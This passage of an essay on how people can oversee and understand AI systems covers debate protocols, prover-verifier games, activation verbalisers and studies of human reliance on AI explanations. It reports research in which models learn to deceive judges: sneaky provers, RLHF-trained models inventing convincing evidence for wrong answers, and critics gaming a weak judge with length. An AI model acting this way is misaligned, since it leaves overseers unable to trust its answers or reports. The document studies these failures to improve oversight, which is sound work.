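Researchers can answer the objection by testing for something that they know and the text doesn't reveal. For example, they train a model to hint at a secret word without using it, and see whether the verbaliser finds the word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original, and recovers the secret word for most of the models. Even before a model had generated any text, the method could also identify what researchers had trained it to do, so it can't have been guessing from the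 model's hints. It did worse than the best existing methods at detecting one kind of misbehaviour that training can cause, but better than a method that had no access to the model's internals.

These tests give an overseer some reason to take a description seriously, but they don't establish whether a particular description is correct. She could treat it as a lead. If it suggests that the system settled on late results because she had mentioned them, the hospital can check this independently of the verbaliser by running the case again without her remark and seeing whether the answer changes.

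### Idealisations and rationalisations

Any human-readable description of a large network will leave out most of what the network does. Philosophers disagree about whether such simplified explanations can give real understanding.

Fleisher defends them, using a tool called LIME as the main example. To explain one decision by a complex network, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records how the network classifies each. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The model adds up the input's features, each multiplied by a weight, and these weights are the explanation. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a network used snow in the background to distinguish wolves from huskies.

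Critics reply that LIME only rationalises the network's decisions. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding" because it gives people a false impression that they understand the network. In Fleisher's reconstruction, the critics start from the facts that the simple model in explanations like LIME's doesn't compute the same function as the network and sometimes gives different answers. They then assume that an explanation with both faults probably can't provide much understanding.

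Fleisher rejects this assumption because scientific models often have both faults. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, yet students who learn it understand, to a significant degree, why objects fall. Fleisher holds that someone understands why a thing happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and can use that information. An idealised model can contain this information while misrepresenting much else.

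This is a good answer to the general objection, but it doesn't show that any particular simplification is harmless. Suppose the hospital has a network that flags a prescription only if the test result is late *and* the patient's kidneys are failing. A linear model fitted equally to all four combinations gives this formula, where *L* is 1 if the result is late and *K* is 1 if the kidneys are failing:

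risk = −0.25 + 0.5*L* + 0.5*K*

If LIME's approximation flags every patient who scores above 0.5, it always agrees with the network, because only a patient with both problems reaches 0.75. Yet an overseer who sees only the two weights could easily conclude that a late result adds to the risk for every patient, when it makes no difference to the network's decision about patients with healthy kidneys. She can learn from the weights if she knows that LIME adds up separate effects and can't represent combinations, much as an engineer can use Newton's theory safely by knowing where it is inaccurate.

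Fleisher's defence also does little to justify a chain of thought that leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. An idealisation can distort many details as long as it keeps the causes that matter for its purpose. If the hint determined the answer, the chain of thought replaces the most important cause with an argument, which is much closer to what the critics mean by a rationalisation.

A faithful explanation of a network may explain nothing about the world. Learning that the network called an animal a wolf because of the snow explains the network's answer, but not what makes the animal a wolf. Unlike Fleisher, Beisbart asks in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* when scientists can understand the world through a network. Beisbart's example is a set of networks that predicted the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers used hardly any scientific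 knowledge about weather to build them.

Beisbart argues that scientists could use such a network to understand why a storm happened only if they had an explanation that is correct at least in its central respects. They would also have to accept the explanation, be justified in accepting it, and be able to draw inferences from it. The main difficulty is that they typically don't know whether the network contains an explanation at all. It might have captured something like the laws that govern the weather, or only patterns that happen to predict it. Since they can't tell which, they can't accept or use the explanation even if it is there.

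One could reply that interpretability may eventually let scientists tell whether an explanation reports how a network reached its answer. Beisbart's doubt is about what scientists typically know now about networks that weren't designed to be explainable. Beisbart also accepts that scientists can use a network to find clues for a fuller investigation. Suppose a network accurately predicted which hospital patients would end up with too much antibiotic in their blood, and LIME gave a large weight to the hour of the blood test. Staff would still not understand the overdoses, but they would have a reason to ask the laboratory what happens to samples that arrive at night.

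## Checking an explanation in parts

The dosing fault can be explained in one sentence, so the overseer can consider the whole explanation at once. Suppose the hospital next has the AI system rewrite the software that calculates doses for every drug. The system produces a 200-step argument that the new software can never prescribe more than the safe limit. The head of medication safety could follow any one step if someone explained the terms, but she can't hold all 200 in mind.

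She may still be able to judge the argument, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do.

### One false step in 200

Suppose the argument needs every step and exactly one is false. If she checks 20 steps at random, she has a one in ten chance of finding the error. She would have to check 190 to raise that chance to 95%. Random checks work much better when errors are common. If ten steps were false, checking 20 would find at least one about two times in three.

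If a critic points to the false step in an explanation, the overseer has to judge only that step. She doesn't have to trust the critic, as long as she can tell for herself that the step is false. If the step concerns the chemistry of a drug she has never heard of, she again faces Goldman's problem of choosing between experts.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much a judge needs to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or names a step that doesn't follow. The judge then checks that step against the two earlier results it uses. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge needs at most about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of information, which is 11 bits for 200 steps and 23 for a million.

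The proof assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so Bob never misses an error. A real critic might miss one, so its silence is hard to interpret. Suppose the argument has a 10% chance of containing an error, and the critic never objects to a sound argument. If the critic catches 80% of errors, its silence lowers the chance of an error to about 2%. If it catches only 10%, the chance is still about 9%.

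### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using AI systems as each other's critics. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The method was mainly meant for training AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly, but an overseer could also use it to examine finished work.

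*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large code change, and a second claims that a particular function gives the wrong result. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second objects to a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version is in use, without understanding the rest of the change.

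Irving and colleagues' theoretical result concerns which questions such a procedure could settle. Without debate, a judge with limited time can settle questions in a class called NP, where a "yes" has a proof short enough to check. With debate and perfect play, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. ("Limited" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

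A board game shows where the extra power comes from. A written proof that the first player can force a win might need a response to every possible sequence of moves, which could make it far too long to check. But two debaters can play the game instead. If the first player can force a win, a perfect debater playing first will win whatever the opponent does, and the judge only has to look at the final position.

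Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the proposal also needs lying to be harder than refuting a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that if lies are easier to refute than the truth, the best debaters should never lie. It seems plausible that lies are easier to refute, because an argument for a false conclusion must go wrong somewhere, and an opponent needs only one mistake to refute it, but the opponent still has to find that mistake.

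### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated-argument problem.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a very large number, RSA-2048, which mathematicians can show is not prime although nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X, and so no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, since a judge might see that finding factors is unusually hard. They found less obvious versions of the problem in the physics questions their debaters argued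 about.

To build such an argument, a debater picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After enough rounds, they have probably made several false claims without knowing which.

An honest opponent can then say only that each step has a small chance of being false. This may be a serious objection, because if each of 200 steps independently has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that they are all true is only about 37%. But a dishonest critic could make the same objection to a sound argument, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust a multi-step argument only when random checks would be enough, either because it is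 fairly short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation can be short in the form an AI system uses but too long to write out in steps that people can judge, so even an honest system may be unable to give a shorter argument. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano note that experience can justify a human expert's confidence in an answer even if the expert couldn't write a proof that a layperson could check.

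### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the critic to find the error. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, works roughly like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks it into smaller claims that support her answer.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice chooses one claim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
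4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

If Alice correctly identifies the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size and Bob loses the same number. Suppose she divides the 200 steps into four parts, and neither of them knows which part contains the false step. Bob gives each part a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice will probably choose a sound part, so his estimate for it will be off by 25 percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, his estimate will be off by only about six points. Bob can therefore defend himself against an obfuscated argument by being suitably uncertain. The paper proves that he can do this on average without much more computing power than Alice, although the computing power required rises steeply with the number of claims in each round.

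But Bob could give the same estimates if all 200 steps were true, and an honest Alice would then do little better than a liar. So the protocol can reward her only for *stable* arguments, in which small chances of error in the smaller claims don't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if errors that occur in each claim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

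Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, at least half would still support the drug. In this example, ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all 200 of its steps, ρ is 200. A 0.5% chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion certain to fail, if the errors were arranged so that exactly one step was false each time.

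The protocol also assumes that an honest prover can answer all the smaller claims correctly and that the final human judgment is accurate. Its guarantee covers the average question rather than every question. If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the protocol rejects them, which is safe but not very helpful. The paper's July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

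*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens the guarantee so that honesty is the best policy on each question. Bob now either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, and she loses, or chooses a claim to examine. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers on a subject support her, when in fact most don't. Then at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support her, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. Ten such checks would catch her about 94% of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, Bob may have to check all 50.

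They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgment is the answers people give. The 200-step argument is therefore close to the worst case. The overseer has only one step to judge if the critic knows which is false, but she may have to check nearly all of them if nobody knows. For mathematical claims of this kind, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check.

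### Training AI systems to be easy to check

Another approach is to train an AI system to write arguments whose errors are easier to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility. They trained language models on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, in three roles:

- A *helpful prover* earns a reward for a correct solution, and a larger one if the solution convinces the verifier.
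- A *sneaky prover* earns its reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.
- A *verifier*, which is a smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The researchers trained the verifier and the provers in alternating rounds. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the provers had trained only against a small model. The same training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who judged its solutions less accurately.

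Training the prover to write legible solutions made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved about 80%. They tried to avoid the tax by having one model solve each problem and a translator rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. In their experiment, 57.0% of the solver's answers were correct, compared with 56.9% after translation. The prover in their own version of the original game got only 22.3% right, though they suspect this was partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution.

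Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached it. A translator could meet their definition by writing a new argument for the same answer. That would be fine for an overseer who only wants to know whether the answer is right, and Kirchner and colleagues explicitly distinguish legibility from explaining a model's reasoning.

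### Experiments with judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that early experiments on debate had mixed results. Short debates about a text didn't make judges more accurate. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly. An overseer may be in either position, since she can't read the code but can read the laboratory's records.

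Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a claim about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with the wrong general belief about the topic. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for either the true or the false answer.

| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
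|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements from debate were statistically significant. But the judges who decided alone began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may have come from becoming less sure of a mistaken belief. An accuracy of 57.6% is also far too low for approving hospital software. Voting did better, but discussing the debate with other people didn't help.

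Model judges did worse. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of the same model discussed their verdicts, a lone correct copy gave in more often than a lone incorrect one. In panels of different models, the lone incorrect model gave in more often. This is another reason not to count agreement between copies as independent support.

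Rhetoric can also affect human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stay with the judge. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

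*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain when a critic is useful. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

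In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. One judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. An overseer could easily make the same mistake, since reading a good objection can feel like having checked the work. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. In this experiment, the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, so the hospital might get most of what debate offers from one good critique.

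Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI consultants resolve their disagreements step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. A weak judge may find agreement easier to follow, but if the consultants agree on a mistake, she has no disagreement to warn her of it.

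During training, AI systems can also learn what persuades a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers stopped this by limiting its criticisms to 150 words. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

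### Whether anyone understands the whole

Suppose the hospital does all this well. A critic with a good record objects to step 137, the overseer finds that the step is sound, and random checks of other steps reveal no errors. She now has a much better reason to rely on the conclusion, but she may understand very little about why the software is safe, just as the person who looks up the library's version learns almost nothing about the program.

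Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily produce understanding. If 200 people each confirmed one step, the hospital would have excellent evidence that the argument was sound, even if none of the checkers knew what it was for. They wouldn't meet Boyd's condition for group understanding, because they wouldn't recognise that they were trying to understand something together. If the board asked what would happen when a patient's weight was missing, somebody would still have to work out which steps mattered and how they fitted together.

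The overseer could do this if the argument had an outline she could follow. For example, its 200 steps might support two main claims: the software never calculates a dose from missing information, and it never exceeds the dose limit for the information it has. If she sees why these two claims make the software safe, she can explain it to the board and apply the same reasoning to a case where the patient's weight is missing, while relying on others for the details. Her understanding would be partial and depend on the checkers, much as Watson's depended on Holmes.

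Debate could deepen an overseer's understanding by showing her a rival explanation and the evidence against it. But she could also pick the right winner without learning anything she could apply to other questions. Carro and colleagues came close to testing this by having some people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

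## What people do and believe when AI systems explain themselves

An explanation should help an overseer accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but a bad one may persuade her to approve a mistake or leave her thinking she understands something she doesn't. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly with people who judged reviews, solved mazes or answered quiz questions, so the results are only a rough guide to how the hospital's head of medication safety would behave.

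### Accepting right and wrong answers

When an AI system is much more accurate than the people it advises, even a useless explanation will raise their scores if it makes them follow the system more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and a third group saw both plus an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

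On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, but the difference was not significant. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations improved people's answers when the system was right but made them worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped by about 5% even when the system was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easier to see.

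Better explanations didn't raise accuracy either. On the logic questions, participants who saw human-written explanations that adapted to the system's confidence were no more accurate than those who saw only the confidence, though more of them found the system's help useful (63% compared with 45%).

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

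| People with AI compared with | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| People or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better | −0.54 |

AI advice usually made people more accurate, but not as accurate as the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explaining the advice made no significant difference.

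Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the last two rows. In both, the AI system was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the system's help. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept all of the system's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than a system at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it.

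That is a bad sign for people who oversee systems more capable than themselves. But the effects varied greatly between experiments, and an average can hide a few kinds of explanation that work. Hospitals also have reasons besides accuracy to keep an overseer, such as having someone responsible for the decision.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The leading account of these mixed results is that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through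 a wall whenever the system was wrong.

The researchers measured over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted the system's wrong answers. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on small or medium mazes. On large mazes, which took much longer to solve, highlighting reduced over-reliance by 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). Routes written out as directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them took so much work. In a small extra test, the system's route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

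Over-reliance also fell, by 0.93 on the same scale, when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain by it. In the researchers' pilot tests, people working alone got 83.5% of the mazes right, so someone who accepted every suggestion would have done only slightly worse for far less work. An overseer whose AI system is nearly always right is also tempted to accept its answers unchecked, but in medicine a patient may be harmed as a result.

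Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply the same idea to earlier research. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in only five of the 29 results in their table. In all five, people and the AI system together did better than either alone. That also happened in three other cases, but there people did as well without explanations. Since Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, this is weaker evidence than the maze experiments, which tested predictions made in advance.

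They also argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for this purpose. A reader who learns which words made a system call a review positive knows something about the system, but she still has to read the review to know whether the system is right.

Some explanations make only one kind of answer easy to check. A highlighted route that stays within the walls proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out. Similarly, one prescription that produces an overdose shows that a dosing program is unsafe, but no single prescription can show that it is safe.

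### Explanations from language models

Language models explain themselves fluently, whether they are right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary model. They varied whether each answer was right, included an explanation, and included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

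Sources give people something to check besides the model's own argument. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked an AI system's answers against a document. Some had only the document, while others also saw either relevant passages or a language model's explanation. Both additions made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations made people trust and accept the answers more, and they missed more of the system's errors. People who saw the passages tended to rely on the system too little.

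In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for help that would avoid both problems. People and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

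The researchers then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as people improved with practice, this stopped helping, and the versions that steered them towards an answer began to do harm. A hospital that finds a good way to present explanations would therefore have to keep testing it as its staff gain experience.

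Step-by-step reasoning gives people more places to spot a mistake, but they may not look for one if they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning, some of which contained planted errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. They rarely noticed missing steps, perhaps because they filled in the gaps themselves. A pharmacist reading an AI system's explanation of the overdoses could easily fill in a missing step too, and credit the system with a connection that only she had made.

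### Training that makes wrong answers persuasive

Developers often train language models on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The language model can raise its score by being right more often or by becoming more persuasive when it is wrong.

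Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and could consult the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer or program came from before or after RLHF training. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

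| Task and what the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; approval predicted from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; approval predicted from general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming reward stood in for human approval, because people who check programs often rely on a few simple tests. In all three cases, people approved more answers overall, although the models had barely become more accurate.

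The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the training had made the programs harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a judge wrote. The question-answering model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, people were fooled far less often, which suggests that the problem comes from rewarding models for winning approval.

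These percentages are estimates of *b*, the proportion of wrong answers that come with convincing explanations. If *b* rose from 41% to 65% in the earlier example of a system that is right 90% of the time, the proportion of wrong answers among those that convinced the overseer would rise from about 5% to about 7%.

The models were small even for 2024. The judges also worked under tight time limits, so an overseer with a week to examine a change might do much better. The later experiment by Kenton and colleagues, with a weaker AI model as judge, supports Wen and colleagues' explanation but doesn't show how often newer models fool people.

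### Feeling that one understands

People's overconfidence about helicopters and bicycles is an example of the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood familiar devices, such as zips and flush toilets, write out how each one works, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell because trying to explain a device showed people how little they could say about it.

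Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) found that other people's understanding can produce a similar feeling. Participants read short descriptions of invented natural phenomena. Some read that scientists had explained the phenomenon, and others read that scientists had not yet explained it. Nobody received any of the explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they thought scientists understood the phenomenon. This did not happen when they read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

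Someone who thinks understanding can be shared might welcome this result. The secrecy condition suggests that people were responding to whether they could get the explanation, and access to experts is useful. A person who says "I understand it" might mean that they can get the answer when they need it.

But these participants couldn't have said how the phenomenon worked, or what would have happened if conditions had been different. They had none of the abilities that Hills associates with grasping. They also don't meet Boyd's condition of mutual reliance, since they contributed nothing to the scientists' work. The experiments show that people can feel that they share an understanding when they don't, but leave open whether groups whose members do depend on each other can share one.

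An overseer might get the same feeling from an AI system that is always ready to explain itself. A direct test would repeat Sloman and Rabb's experiment with AI systems in place of the scientists, comparing a system that people can question with one that they can't. Experiments on AI assistance have measured related feelings, with mixed results. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who read unfamiliar code with an AI system's help understood it no better than people without help. Their responses were 11.2% slower on a reaction-time test of mental workload, which showed that they were working harder, but they did not report significantly more effort. So people can misjudge how AI help affects them, though misjudging effort is different from overrating one's understanding.

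Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) apply the psychological research to science, arguing that scientists who rely on AI may suffer from several illusions of understanding. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists may think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also think an AI system has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. If many scientists use the same tools, fewer colleagues will be able to notice what the tools miss.

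Their argument is a prediction from studies of individuals, not a measurement of AI's effect on science. But they identify a risk that a better explanation wouldn't remove. The overseer might understand perfectly how filled-in values cause overdoses and still wrongly believe that the hospital has looked for every cause, even though the AI system could search the code but not watch how nurses give the drug.

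Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would guard against the first illusion with little effort. Before approving the change, the overseer could close the AI system's explanation and write her own. If she can't finish it, she at least knows that she is relying on the system.

### What people learn with an AI system's help

Overseers need skill to recognize bad explanations, and they acquire much of it by doing the kind of work that AI systems now do for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help impedes this learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce the full solution. In early trials, many people in the group without AI had secretly used it, so the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked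 screen recordings. After the tasks, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). InfoQ (2026) reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone overseeing AI-written code most needs. People without AI probably did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

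How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
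| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may already have been more eager to learn. But the best and worst scores both came from people who got a lot of help, so it is hard to attribute the low scores to help itself. Participants also had some sense of the difference in learning, as those without AI correctly reported that they had learned more.

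Heidari and Mohseni cite this experiment to support their advice that new researchers carry out their methods without AI until they are competent. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) provides some further support. Of its 55 participants, those with AI did better on the tasks but worse on a later quiz. Straight after the session, 48% of those with AI could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of those who had worked alone. Those without AI also spent about 24 minutes on the work instead of 16, so some of the difference may come from the extra practice. Remembering a line of code is also not the same as understanding it.

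Other experiments have found no such harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with a code generator did about as well without it as those who had never had one, both immediately and a week later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who could use AI while learning a new topic scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and that the gain lasted at least a week. These students spent less time writing and more time looking for information, which may partly explain the gain.

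The difference may depend on whether AI replaces thinking or prompts more of it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those with links to elite competitions. This second group may have used AI to practise rather than to avoid practising, but an observational study can't establish this.

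In an earlier experiment, reported in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), 221 people made decisions with different kinds of help from an AI system. Those who saw an explanation but no recommendation had to reach the answer themselves, and their average learning score was 0.342, compared with 0.138 for people who received only minimal feedback. A repeat with 270 people gave the same result.

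The hospital could try this with the dosing program. The AI system could show the overseer the line of code and the times of the blood tests, and let her try to work out that late results caused the overdoses before she reads its explanation. This would take longer than telling her the cause, so it makes most sense for faults that are likely to come back in another form. It would also show whether she can work out the cause from the evidence, which she can't learn by agreeing with an explanation she has already read.

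## Machine-checked proofs that no person yet understands

The overseer could check only some of the 200 steps in the argument about the dosing software, so she might have missed a false one. In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof, however long, so people can establish whether a proof is correct before anyone understands why the result is true. AI systems produced many such proofs in 2026, and mathematicians' reactions suggest what people may still lack even when they are sure a result is true.

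### What a proof checker certifies

No mathematician can personally verify every result they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Proof checkers reduce it. The most popular is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and what came before, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

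Lean has had bugs, like any software. But programmers have written its kernel in several languages, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) explains, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Lean's creator, de Moura, adds in the talk *Lean* (2026) that people can export a proof and check it independently.

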